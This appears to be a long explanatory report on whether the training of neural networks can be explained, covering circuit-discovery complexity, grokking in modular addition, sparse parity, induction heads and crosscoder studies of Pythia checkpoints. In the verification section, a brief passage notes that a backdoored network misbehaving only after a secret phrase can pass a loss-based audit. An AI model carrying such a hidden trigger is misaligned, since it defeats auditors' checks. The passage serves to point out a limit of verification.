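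In a sense, such rules do exist. Yampolskiy notes that one could in principle convert any AI into a huge decision tree of "if" statements, which would be human-readable but not human-understandable. Cheng could answer that "human-readable" meant short enough to grasp, but then the argument shows only that no short set of rules has so far matched a language model, which nobody disputes.

Cheng also gives a deeper reason, using the story of Cook Ding from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Chinese text. The cook's best cut depends on many factors, including the angle of his wrist, the gap between the bones and the wear on the blade, and the best value of each depends on all the others. Language consists of separate words and rules, so Cheng concludes that it can't capture such continuously connected quantities even in principle.

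Physics has many counterexamples, such as Newton's law of gravitation, which describes in one line how the planets all pull on one another at the same time. A language model isn't truly continuous anyway, because a computer stores each of its weights in a fixed number of bits. Cheng's historical evidence is much better than the argument built on it. Decades of effort to write down what experts know had limited success, which is a good reason to expect that explaining a language model will be hard. Cheng accepts that partial explanations still have scientific and safety value.

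Cheng also argues that if a larger AI system explained the language model, someone would have to explain the larger system, and so on forever. This regress begins only if people must understand the system that gives an explanation before they can use the explanation. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes the more practical standard of trusting an account of a network once further experiments have confirmed it. If an AI system reports that twelve particular units carry out addition, researchers can switch them off and see whether the network can still add.

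### Understanding the recipe

Lillicrap and Kording accept that a trained network may have no compact description. They propose to understand it instead through its architecture, loss function and learning rule, all of which fit into a few equations.

Lillicrap and Kording argue that some things can't be described briefly. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules need never lose. Nobody has found such a set for Go, and however many rules a player knows, the remaining ones still matter. Everyday knowledge is even harder to condense. No principle generates facts such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that clowns often hold them, so a network has to store them. At the time of their paper, attempts to shrink networks trained on ImageNet usually stalled at about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and the smaller networks were no easier to interpret.

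They also doubt that networks have anything like the temperature of a gas. Gas atoms are interchangeable and soon lose any trace of their past, while each unit in a network may have its own role. This is a fair warning, but a system can have a simple large-scale description without interchangeable parts. Mao and colleagues trained widely different networks, yet the networks' predictions followed similar paths.

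The proposal works better for explaining training than for explaining a network's decisions. It covers the explanation of why the loss falls in stages, which follows from the architecture, the loss, the update rule and a few facts about the data. But the recipe can't explain why one particular network mistakes a dog for a cat. In Summers and Dinneen's experiments, networks trained from the same recipe disagreed on about a tenth of the test photographs. The recipe is also less compact than it looks, because it must include the data set, which *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* calls "undeniably non-compact".

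A person can have everything needed to produce a neural network and still understand very little about it. *Understanding Biology in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld's account, in which people understand something better if they can generate more information about it from less that they have memorized. A developer with a few pages of code and access to the data can generate every weight of a network. But the computer does the generating, and the developer may be unable to answer any question about the network without running it. Wilkenfeld's measure makes sense only if we count what people can work out for themselves.

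Lillicrap and Kording allow that researchers may one day find a language for describing trained networks, and suggest that someone look for a proof if finding one is impossible. They don't claim to have shown that these networks are beyond understanding. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* gives a more hopeful view, that it is reasonable to expect at least *some* description shorter than a list of all the weights and activity.

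### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Complexity theory has produced proofs, but about a narrower question. Many researchers try to explain a network by finding a circuit, a connected part that carries out an identifiable piece of its computation. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how much computation such searches require in the multilayer perceptron, a plain network of stacked layers.

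Adolfi and colleagues call a circuit sufficient for an input if the network gives the same answer when only the units in that circuit remain. One could find a small sufficient circuit by trying every subset of units, but even a network with 100 units has about 10^30 subsets. They asked whether any method could be much faster. In the table, "intractable" means that no method can answer the question in polynomial time for every network, provided that P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe.

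| Question | For one input | For all inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Is there a sufficient circuit with at most *u* units? | Intractable | Intractable, and probably harder |
| Can removing at most *u* units change the answer? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Is there a small set of units that overlaps every sufficient circuit? | Intractable | Intractable |
| Does the answer survive the loss of any *k* units from a chosen set? | Intractable, but feasible if the set is small | Intractable, but feasible if the set and the number of input units are small |
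| What is one sufficient circuit, and one unit that it can't lose? | Feasible | Unknown |
| Which units respond strongly to these examples but not to those? | Feasible | Unknown |

Finding the smallest circuit remains intractable even for networks with few layers. It also doesn't help to accept a slightly larger circuit, because no efficient method can guarantee one that exceeds the smallest by at most a fixed number of units.

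We can check a circuit proposed for one input by running the network once, but checking a circuit proposed for all inputs may be intractable, because it could fail on a single unusual input. Adolfi and colleagues use this difference to explain "interpretability illusions", in which a circuit matches the network on the test data but behaves differently on other inputs.

The feasible questions are more modest, but answering them can still be useful. For example, we can find a sufficient circuit and a unit it can't lose by listing the units and removing more and more of them from the top. With none removed, the network's answer is unchanged. If removing all of them changes it, then at some point removing one more unit must change it. Repeated halving finds such a point in about 20 runs of the network, even with a million units. The units left just before that removal form the circuit, and the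 next unit on the list is the one it can't lose, though many of the others may do nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time if the behaviour hardly changes, works as well as it does because it finds circuits of this sort.

Checking whether an answer depends on any combination of 20 chosen units means trying about a million combinations, which is feasible however large the rest of the network is.

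These theorems concern the worst case, so they leave open whether the networks developers train are easier cases. Adolfi and colleagues consider this possible, but think the experiments so far are evidence against it. The theorems also require a circuit to reproduce the network's answer exactly, and approximate agreement might be easier to achieve. The theorems treat single neurons as the parts of a circuit, and transformers contain multilayer perceptrons, so the results also bear on neuron-level searches in language models.

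AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis in October 2026, so the assumptions behind such theorems deserve some caution. Hundreds of studies rely on the hypothesis, according to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026). It held that no method could solve 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying many small logical conditions at once, in less than exponential time. The new method is still slower than polynomial time, as Root.cz's *OpenAI zveřejnila důkaz vyvracející hypotézu exponenciálního času* explains, so P ≠ NP may well be true and the results in the table stand. But intractable problems vary widely in how long they take to solve, and the best methods for such searches could be much faster than expected.

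A system can also be comprehensible even when finding explanations for its decisions is hard. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) studied the smallest set of input features that settles a decision, like the default in the mortgage example. Finding this set is NP-complete even for decision trees, which people generally regard as readable. Someone can follow every branch of a tree and still have no quick way to find the smallest set.

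### What a verifier still has to understand

None of these limits affects step correctness. Mathematics offers a recent example of checking a proof without fully understanding it. Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof, checked both OpenAI's and Anthropic's disproofs of the exponential time hypothesis. Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy* reports that no human had fully analysed the material at the time of the announcement.

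In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen discusses an OpenAI proof that started from where one of his own papers left off. He presumed that the proof was correct, but wrote, "I don't understand it yet." Checking the calculations might take an afternoon, and he would still not know why anyone would have tried that approach. Similarly, a verifier can confirm every step of a training record without understanding it.

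Proving that training has no shortcut faces a different obstacle. Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory's 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023) describes how hard it has been to prove that problems are hard. Understanding a process doesn't remove this obstacle, as repeated squaring shows. A process we don't understand may still have a shortcut, since RELEX forecasts useful weights that nobody can interpret.

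In the interview, Yampolskiy also mentions Rice's theorem, which implies that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour, such as being friendly. The theorem applies to programs that may run forever, whereas a network that classifies images of a fixed size always finishes. In principle, we could therefore settle any question about the network's answers by trying every image. For black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, that means about 10^236 images. The difficulty is the amount of work, though there may be a quicker way to check some properties.

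The limits of explanation apply directly only to human understanding, but verification still requires some of that understanding, because someone has to decide what to check. For example, whoever sets the tolerance in a training log needs to know which differences matter. The distance between two lists of weights is a poor guide, because even a tiny difference early in training can change many of the finished network's answers.

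The same applies to proofs about the finished network. An auditor who uses zkLLMPoT chooses the text on which the trainer must prove the loss. If the network misbehaves only after a secret phrase, its loss on text without that phrase can look normal. Havlík points out that models may also learn patterns people are unaware of, so the problem can arise without anyone planting it.

Suppose a bank wants its mortgage network not to use applicants' race. A verifier can confirm that race isn't among the hundred inputs, that the bank used the declared data, and that every training step was correct. The bank's training record will pass all these checks even if the network has learned to use the postcode as a substitute for race. Someone who suspects this can easily test it by changing only the postcode on a few thousand applications and comparing the decisions.

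## Has the training of any network been explained from start to finish?

The arguments against full explanation mostly concern large systems, so if any training run has been explained completely, it is most likely a small network's. A complete explanation would derive which mechanism forms, and when, from the update rule, the data and the initial weights, without first looking at the end of the run. Knowing how the finished network works would not be enough.

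### Grokking

The best-understood case is a network that learns modular addition, which is ordinary addition followed by taking a remainder. On a clock, five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, because 14 divided by 12 leaves 2. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add with a modulus of 113. They trained the main network on 30% of the 113 · 113 = 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, about 3,830, and tested it on the rest.

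This network had one attention layer, which brings the two numbers together, followed by 512 hidden units. Every step used all the training pairs. The optimizer, AdamW, also applied weight decay, which in this experiment multiplied each weight by 0.999 at every step. A weight with no gradient to counteract the decay would therefore halve in about 700 steps.

The network soon got all the training pairs right, but for thousands of steps it did badly on the others. After about 10,000 steps, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had first reported such delayed jumps in 2022 and called them grokking.

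The delay was much longer with less weight decay, and the networks never grokked without weight decay or some other pressure towards simple solutions. With enough training pairs, there was no delay, and the training and test losses fell together.

### Adding with waves

Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights how the finished network adds. It places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. With a modulus of 5, we can follow the calculation by hand. Each number n has an angle of 72 · n degrees, so five steps make a full circle. The network would add 3 and 4 like this:

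1. The input weights turn each number into the cosine and sine of its angle. For 3 the angle is 216°, with cosine −0.81 and sine −0.59. For 4 it is 288°, with cosine 0.31 and sine −0.95.
2. The attention layer and the hidden units combine these numbers with two identities from trigonometry, cos(A + B) = cos A · cos B − sin A · sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A · cos B + cos A · sin B. The results are −0.81 and 0.59, the cosine and sine of 144°, which is the angle of the number 2.
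3. The output weights give each possible answer a score, which is the cosine of the difference between its angle and 144°. The cosine is largest when the difference is zero, so 2 wins.

A single wave works poorly for a large modulus because the highest scores are too close together. With 113 numbers on the circle, the right answer would score 1 and the runner-up 0.9985. The network therefore does the same calculation at several frequencies and adds up the scores. At each frequency, the step from one number to the next covers a different angle. The table shows the calculation for 3 + 4 with a modulus of 5, where the second wave moves by 144° per number.

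| Possible answer | Score from the 72° wave | Score from the 144° wave | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |

The right answer now leads by 2.5 instead of 0.69.

The network for 113 used five frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found them with a Fourier transform, which splits a list of numbers into waves. They then tested their account by changing the network, and the results are unusually strong evidence about how a trained network works. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss a lot, while keeping those five and removing everything else lowered it by 70%. Replacing 433 of the hidden units with simple formulas made of sines and cosines raised the loss by only 3% and left the accuracy unchanged.

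### Progress that accuracy doesn't show

With the algorithm in hand, Nanda and colleagues went back to earlier checkpoints and measured how much of it was already there. They used two measures:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output scores. It falls as the adding mechanism improves.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training pairs when the five key frequencies are missing. A memorized answer is spread over many frequencies, so losing five hardly matters. Excluded loss therefore rises when the network starts to rely on the adding mechanism instead of its memory.

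| Phase | Steps | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | High | High | Falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Still high | Starts to fall | Rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

The ordinary loss curves were almost flat for 8,000 steps while the network was replacing one method with another. The jump came only when weight decay removed the memorized answers, which by then were no longer needed.

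Vikrant Varma and colleagues explained in 2023 why weight decay would favour the adding mechanism. Memorizing more pairs takes larger weights, while the adding mechanism handles any number of pairs with the same weights. With enough training pairs, adding therefore needs smaller weights than memorizing. If so, a network that has grokked should go back to memorizing when its training continues on far fewer pairs. Varma and colleagues predicted this and then observed it, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research. Few results in this area were predicted before they were observed.

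The two progress measures depend on knowing the finished mechanism. The review points out that researchers usually derive such measures from that mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Someone watching the run at step 5,000 would not have known which five frequencies to keep. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the jump will come.

The phases can also differ between networks. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trained a simpler network, with one hidden layer and no attention, on 75% of the pairs for a modulus of 23. While it was still memorizing, its accuracy on the test pairs reached about 70%. But the pairs it got right were mirror images of training pairs, such as 4 + 3 when the training data contained 3 + 4, and the network's design treats the two alike. It failed on all the others.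 When the test loss then fell sharply, the weights were still growing overall, whereas in Nanda and colleagues' network they were shrinking by that stage. The sequence "memorization, circuit formation, cleanup" therefore describes particular runs and has not yet been shown to hold for grokking in general.

### Hidden progress derived on paper

For another task, sparse parity, researchers derived the hidden progress from the update rule. Sparse parity is an easier version of Abbe and Sandon's odd-or-even task, with a label that depends on only a few hidden positions out of n. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many types of network on sparse parity with up to 30 bits and two to four hidden positions, and every type could learn it. Accuracy typically stayed at coin-toss level for a long time and then rose sharply.

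None of a million runs finished almost immediately, though some should have if the weights wandered at random until they hit the right positions. The time a run took also depended mainly on its initial weights and much less on which random examples it saw.

The gradient explains why. If we write each bit as +1 or −1, the label is the product of the hidden bits. Suppose there are five bits, the first two are the hidden ones, and the network is a single ReLU unit with all five weights at 1. The loss is minus the label times the output. Averaged over all 32 inputs, the gradient is −3/16 for each of the first two weights and +1/16 for each of the other three. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step raises the first two weights to about 1.019 and lowers the others to about 0.994. A single unit can't compute the odd-or-even rule, so its accuracy is still too low to be useful, but its two larger weights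 already show which bits are the hidden ones.

The same happens with more bits, though the difference between the gradients gets smaller. With k hidden positions, detecting the difference reliably takes roughly n^(k−1) examples. Barak and colleagues therefore used a simple progress measure, the largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value. This distance grew during the plateau, and it distinguished real learning from training on random labels.

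They could solve one special network completely. It splits the bits into k blocks with one hidden position in each, computes a weighted sum for every block, and multiplies the sums. Suppose there are three blocks and all weights start at 1. The gradient for each hidden position's weight w is then the product of the other two such weights, up to its sign. Under gradient flow this gives

dw/dt = w², so w(t) = 1 / (1 − t)

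and all the other weights stay at 1. If each block has 101 bits, the hundred irrelevant ones typically add up to something around 10 or −10, which drowns out a small w. Halfway to t = 1, w has doubled to 2, but the accuracy is only 50.2%. At t = 0.9, w is 10 and the accuracy is about 66%. At t = 0.99, w is 100 and practically every answer is right. The formula predicts the plateau, the jump and the steady growth underneath, and we never have to run the training.

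The theory is much weaker for ordinary networks. Barak and colleagues proved that networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units learn the task, but only from a special set of initial weights and with batches of roughly n^k examples, which are large enough to reveal the hidden positions in a single step. The proof doesn't cover the experiments in which networks that started from ordinary random weights learned the task, even from one example at a time.

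### Holding part of a network fixed

Progress measures show that something grows before the accuracy jumps, but they don't prove that it causes the jump. To test that, researchers have to intervene during training. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* for induction heads, a mechanism found in most language models.

Attention heads are the parts of a transformer that carry information from one position in a text to another. An induction head is an attention head that continues repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" occurred earlier in a text and the latest word is "Mrs", the induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely to be predicted next. It relies on a head in an earlier layer, which records at each word's position the word that came before it. The induction head finds the position where the recorded word matches the latest word.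 In this example, "Mrs" is recorded at the position of "Dalloway", so the induction head copies "Dalloway" to the output.

Singh and colleagues trained transformers with two attention layers on an artificial version of this problem. Each sequence contained two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then one of the characters again, whose label the network had to supply. The labels changed at random from sequence to sequence, so the network could not memorize them. For a long time the network guessed between the two labels it had just seen, with 50% accuracy. Then the induction heads formed and accuracy rose to 99.99%.

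Next, Singh and colleagues retrained the network with a single head in its second layer. They used a method they call clamping, in which they held chosen internal activity from the first step at the values a finished mechanism would produce, so that the network had to learn only the rest.

| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Course of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Everything | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 steps |
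| Attention to the previous item | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first layer | Matching and copying | A sharper drop, over about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | First layer and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Matching | Nearly smooth |
| First layer and matching | Copying | Smooth |

The network learns each of the three parts (the first layer, matching and copying) smoothly if the other two already work. The plateau and the sudden drop appear when several parts have to develop together, because each is of little use without the others. Barak and colleagues' three-block network has a plateau for the same reason, as its small weights multiply one another's gradients. These experiments also show that copying, which most earlier work treated as the easy part, can delay the whole mechanism.

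The experiments establish which parts depend on one another, but not that one must be complete before the next can start, so the parts may not have to form in a fixed order.

They do explain some differences in timing. When Singh and colleagues used more kinds of characters, the jump came later, and clamping showed that the change had slowed matching but not copying. Using more labels slowed copying instead. The separate parts also train much faster than the full network, so a developer might be able to test the effect of a change in the data without a full run. But the developer would need to know the finished mechanism well enough to supply its parts.

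The normal network had eight heads in its second layer, and several became induction heads. Singh and colleagues also trained each of the eight with the other seven switched off, and every one could learn the task. The head that learned fastest alone was also the first to emerge in the full network. After that, the order in which heads emerged no longer matched how fast they learned alone, perhaps because the first head changes what the others can still contribute.

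### Which feature comes first?

Researchers have recently tried to use the update rule to derive the order in which features appear. Deep linear networks learn the strongest patterns first. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) extends this idea to other networks with two layers and very small initial weights.

The theory divides the hidden units into dormant ones, with weights still close to zero, and active ones. Dormant units barely affect the output, so they develop independently. Each turns towards a pattern in the network's remaining errors, and the better the match, the faster the unit grows. The first to pass a certain size becomes active. The active units then adjust together, which lowers the loss and changes the remaining errors, and the units that are still dormant turn towards patterns in the new errors. For each round, the theory predicts which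 feature the network will learn, approximately when, and how much the loss will drop.

Kunin and colleagues tested this on addition with a modulus of 20. The input code for each number was a shifted copy of the same curve, a mixture of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. According to the theory, the loss at each stage is the sum of the squared strengths of the waves not yet learned, divided by 20, so it should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31, then to zero. The real network learned the waves from strongest to weakest, and its training closely matched a simulation of the theory. The estimated minimum wait for a wave is inversely proportional to the cube of its strength, so with dormant units of the same size, it is eight times as long for a wave half as strong.

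Most experiments on modular addition, including those of Nanda and colleagues, encode each number more simply, as a list with a 1 in that number's place and zeros elsewhere. This list contains all the waves at equal strength, so this rule doesn't predict which one the network learns first.

He and colleagues found that the random initial weights decide the matter. We can write any list of weights as a mixture of waves, so at the start each hidden unit contains every frequency, both in its input weights and in its output weights. At the end only one frequency is left in each unit, and the phase of the output wave (how far it is shifted along) is twice the phase of the input wave. Let α and β be the sizes of the input and output waves at one frequency, D the angle by which they depart from this phase rule, and p the modulus. Early in training,

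dα/dt ≈ 2p · α · β · cos D

dβ/dt ≈ p · α² · cos D

No other frequency or unit appears in these equations. A wave that already follows the rule has cos D = 1 and at first grows twice as fast as one that is 60° off, where cos D = 0.5. Since growth depends on the sizes, the lead keeps widening. Training also reduces D. If α and β start out equal, a wave that starts 60° off is only about 3.5° off by the time β has doubled.

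He and colleagues proved that if all the waves in a unit start at the same size, the one with the smallest departure from the rule will very probably come to dominate. Anyone with the initial weights can therefore predict a unit's final frequency without training the network, which is a shortcut to one property of the later network. If the starting sizes differ, the dominant wave is typically one that is both fairly large at the start and close to the rule.

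The proofs cover gradient flow from very small weights, with x² as the activation function and every possible pair in the training data. This leaves no unseen pairs to generalize to, so the theorems don't derive grokking. He and colleagues inferred the stages of grokking from measurements. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to a derivation. It approximates the gradient from statistics of the incomplete training set and includes weight decay. In its control experiments, the leading terms of this approximation were enough for a network to generalize.

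### Objections to the addition example

Later work showed that networks don't always learn Nanda and colleagues' algorithm for this task. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported in 2023 that some networks average the two points on the circle instead of rotating one by the other, and named this the pizza algorithm. The average is a weak signal when the points are nearly opposite. Units in He and colleagues' network have the same weakness, which the network reduces but doesn't eliminate by combining many of them. In an idealized version with a modulus of 23, the scores for 3 + 4 are proportional to 10.5 for 7 (the right answer), 4.75 for both 6 and 8 (twice 3 and twice 4), and −1 for every other answer. Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in 2025 that these methods are variants of one more general algorithm. Knowing the task and the update rule isn't enough to tell which method a network will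 learn, because the architecture and the initial weights matter too.

Another objection, from *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), is that decoding this network depended on researchers who already knew enough mathematics to recognize Fourier structure. The example is therefore a poor guide to networks whose features don't resemble familiar mathematics, but the explanation is no less reliable, since the tests that removed frequencies would have failed if it were wrong. The theories also benefited from prior knowledge, because He and colleagues looked for waves in the initial weights after others had found them in trained networks.

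The main objection is that naming phases doesn't derive each state from the last. "Circuit formation" covers 8,000 steps, and the name doesn't specify how step 5,001 changes the weights. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the wave account explains why a compact solution exists, but does not prove that gradient descent must find it quickly. Nanda and colleagues never claimed otherwise, but a complete explanation would have to predict when the mechanism will form, and theirs doesn't.

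### What is predicted and what is only described

Nobody has explained the training of an ordinary nonlinear network from start to finish. The table sorts what researchers know about each case.

| Case | Predicted | Described afterwards | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition in a small transformer | The return to memorizing on fewer pairs | The algorithm and the three phases | The time of the jump, and why these five frequencies |
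| Addition in two-layer networks | Each unit's frequency, or the order of the waves if their strengths differ | The stages of grokking | Most of the later course on incomplete data |
| Sparse parity | The first movements of the weights, and the full course for the three-block network | Steady movement during the plateau in ordinary networks | Why small batches and ordinary random weights work so well |
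| Induction heads | Nothing directly from the update rule | Three interdependent parts, and what delays each | The exact timing, and the order of the later heads |

The three-block network and the deep linear networks that people can solve on paper come closest to having their training fully explained. In these cases, one formula both explains the course of training and makes it unnecessary to run the training steps. For the transformer that learned to add, researchers understand the trained network far better than how training produced it, and they had to train the network before they could explain either.

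## How far can the training of a language model be followed from inside?

Nanda and colleagues could look for an adding mechanism in the checkpoints of their small transformer because they already knew how the finished network added. Nobody understands a whole language model that well, so researchers who study a language model's training follow selected parts, such as the features that respond to plural nouns or the attention heads that copy a name. They can do this only if somebody saved checkpoints at many points in the run.

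### Public checkpoint series

Developers usually publish only the finished model, but the research group EleutherAI published 154 checkpoints for each model in its Pythia family of language models. The models have up to 12 billion weights, and EleutherAI trained them all on the same data set, for about 300 billion tokens each. The checkpoints cover the random initial state, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every thousandth step up to 143,000. Outsiders can therefore study how these models changed during training without paying to train them.

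The checkpoints still leave out most of the trajectory. The weights change 1,000 times between one late checkpoint and the next, while the model processes about 2.1 billion tokens. The gaps matter most around step 1,000, because several studies found rapid changes there. The series has no checkpoint between steps 512 and 1,000 or between 1,000 and 2,000, so nobody can tell from it whether such a change took ten steps or several hundred. Other series have worse gaps. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) considered two other open model families, BLOOM and OLMo, for *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, but BLOOM had too few checkpoints for their purpose and both lacked early ones.

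In *Position*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue that a science of AI has to study training as well as the models it produces. They object to a "fix it in post" mentality, named after film-makers' habit of leaving mistakes to be fixed in editing. For example, when the image generator DALL-E 2 drew mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI secretly added words like "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which left the bias in the model.

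Their main argument is that an account of a training process can apply to every model the process produces, while an account of a finished network may apply only to that network. Studying only the finished network can also be misleading. Some neurons in image networks respond to a single class of object, so they seemed like natural units for explaining how the networks work. Later experiments showed that these neurons harm the network's performance, and a study of training explained them as leftovers from an early phase.

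Biderman and colleagues would measure progress by whether researchers can predict a property of a model before training ends, then change a run that is going wrong, and eventually design training to produce the properties they want. Scaling laws already predict the loss, but Biderman and colleagues add that someone can fit a curve to past runs without understanding them, so good predictions are not enough for a theory.

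### One set of features for many checkpoints

A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, which it updates layer by layer. In Pythia-160M, which has 160 million weights, the list has 768 entries. Researchers try to write this list as a sum of a few features, each with a fixed direction and a strength that depends on the text. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that learns these directions. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) used sparse autoencoders to find when concepts emerge during training, and reported clear thresholds. But autoencoders trained on different checkpoints each learn their own set of features, so feature 12 in one does not correspond to feature 12 in another.

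A crosscoder solves this by learning one set of features for all the checkpoints together. It reads the activity of every checkpoint on the same piece of text and computes a single list of feature strengths. From that list it reconstructs each checkpoint's activity:

a_c(x) ≈ b_c + f_1(x) · d_(1,c) + f_2(x) · d_(2,c) + …

Here a_c(x) is the activity of checkpoint c on token x, and b_c is a constant. Feature 1 has the same strength f_1(x) at every checkpoint, but its direction d_(1,c) can differ between checkpoints. The crosscoder's training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalizes using many features, so a feature's direction has almost zero length at any checkpoint where the feature is useless.

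Suppose a feature for plural nouns has the vector (0, 0) at step 512, (0.3, 0.4) at step 2,000 and (0.8, 0.6) at step 10,000. The vector's length grows from 0 to 0.5 to 1, so the feature appears and then strengthens. The vector also turns by about 16 degrees between the last two checkpoints.

Ge and colleagues trained crosscoders on the middle layers of Pythia-160M and of a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights. They used 32 of the 154 checkpoints because each additional checkpoint requires more computation. Some features already existed in the randomly initialized network, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then slowly faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted for more than 60% of the checkpoints.

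Directions also changed abruptly around step 1,000. The directions before and after that step were almost at right angles, as two unrelated directions in 768 dimensions usually are. The earlier direction may mean very little for a feature that barely existed before then. The overall pattern was much the same in two Pythia-160M models with other random seeds, in a GPT-2 model, and with a different collection of text.

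The loss had already fallen a long way by then. Ge and colleagues attribute this to the models first learning how common each token is and which tokens tend to follow which. The loss came close to the lowest value achievable with this information alone. Trott's *How a model got its weights* describes independent evidence from models with about 124 million weights. Their predictions were closest to plain token frequencies around step 1,000, and then to counts of two-, three-, four- and five-token sequences, in that order.

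More complex features tended to form later, but the relationship was weak. Ge and colleagues had another language model rate the complexity of 100 features from 1 to 5. The correlation between these ratings and the time each feature peaked was 0.31, so complexity accounts for about a tenth of the variation in timing.

The test of whether the features matter used sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", in which the verb has to agree with a noun several words back. Features for plural nouns appeared first, and features that mark the end of a phrase like "near the desk" came later. Removing a few dozen of the most important features from the model's activity consistently disrupted its performance, and keeping only those features largely preserved it. Random features had much less effect. On a harder task, in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something,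 keeping only the top features did not restore the performance.

### When does a model start to use a feature?

A feature can be present in a model before it contributes to a given task. In *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) therefore measured how much each feature contributes at each checkpoint. They estimated how much the model's preference for the correct verb would drop if the feature's strength were zero, then divided the drop at each checkpoint by the total across all checkpoints. If the drops at three checkpoints are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the feature's shares are 10%, 30% and 60%.

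They applied this to Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM models with about a billion weights each, and chose checkpoints near where accuracy or internal activity changed most. Pythia's accuracy on verb agreement rose from about 50% (chance level) to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens. The table gives the shares of some Pythia features.

| What the feature responds to | After 1 billion tokens | After 4 billion | After 286 billion |
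|---|---|---|---|
| Words with the ending "-ists" | 45% | 41% | 14% |
| The noun "woman" | 55% | 10% | 34% |
| Plural nouns for people | 2% | 68% | 30% |
| Nouns made from verbs, such as "reactions" | 0% | 18% | 82% |
| Prepositions | 0% | 1% | 99% |

The model relied more on particular words and endings early in training, and more on grammatical classes later. The features kept changing long after the accuracy had levelled off. In BLOOM, which learned many languages, features shared by several languages replaced some that had worked for one. This happened much less for Hindi and Arabic, whose verbs follow more complicated rules.

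The shares are estimated from gradients, so Bayazit and colleagues checked them by removing the top features one at a time and measuring the effects. For pairs of checkpoints, the estimated shares had an average rank correlation of about 0.95 with the measured effects in both Pythia and OLMo. The lengths of the feature directions correlated less closely with the effects, at 0.79 for Pythia and 0.84 for OLMo. Length, which Ge and colleagues used to date their features, is therefore a decent guide to when a feature exists but a poorer guide to when the model uses it for a particular task.

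These removal tests show that a checkpoint uses a feature, but not why training produced that feature, because the researchers changed the model's activity only after training.

### The same circuit with different parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed whole circuits instead of single features. They studied four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each of the 154 checkpoints, they searched automatically for the smallest set of connections that kept at least 80% of the model's performance. The search ranks connections by an estimate of their importance, so the circuit it finds may not be the smallest.

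Their most detailed example is the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". In Pythia-160M the circuit works roughly as follows.

1. Induction heads detect that one of the names, John, has occurred before.
2. A second group of heads passes on which name this was and where it stood.
3. Name-mover heads use this information to copy the other name, Mary, to the output. Other heads lower the score of the repeated name.

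Most of these heads formed at similar points in training across models of different sizes. Induction heads usually emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and name-mover heads after 2 to 8 billion. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not learn the tasks any sooner. On the name task, the models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion. A developer could therefore use a small model to forecast roughly when a larger one will acquire a simple ability. But the Pythia models share their data and most of their design, so the forecast might fail for models with different data or a different design.

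Individual heads were much less stable than the abilities they supported. One head in Pythia-160M began acting as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance hardly changed. Near the end of training, the head that did most to continue sequences such as "Thursday, Friday" lost this function just as a head in another layer gained it.

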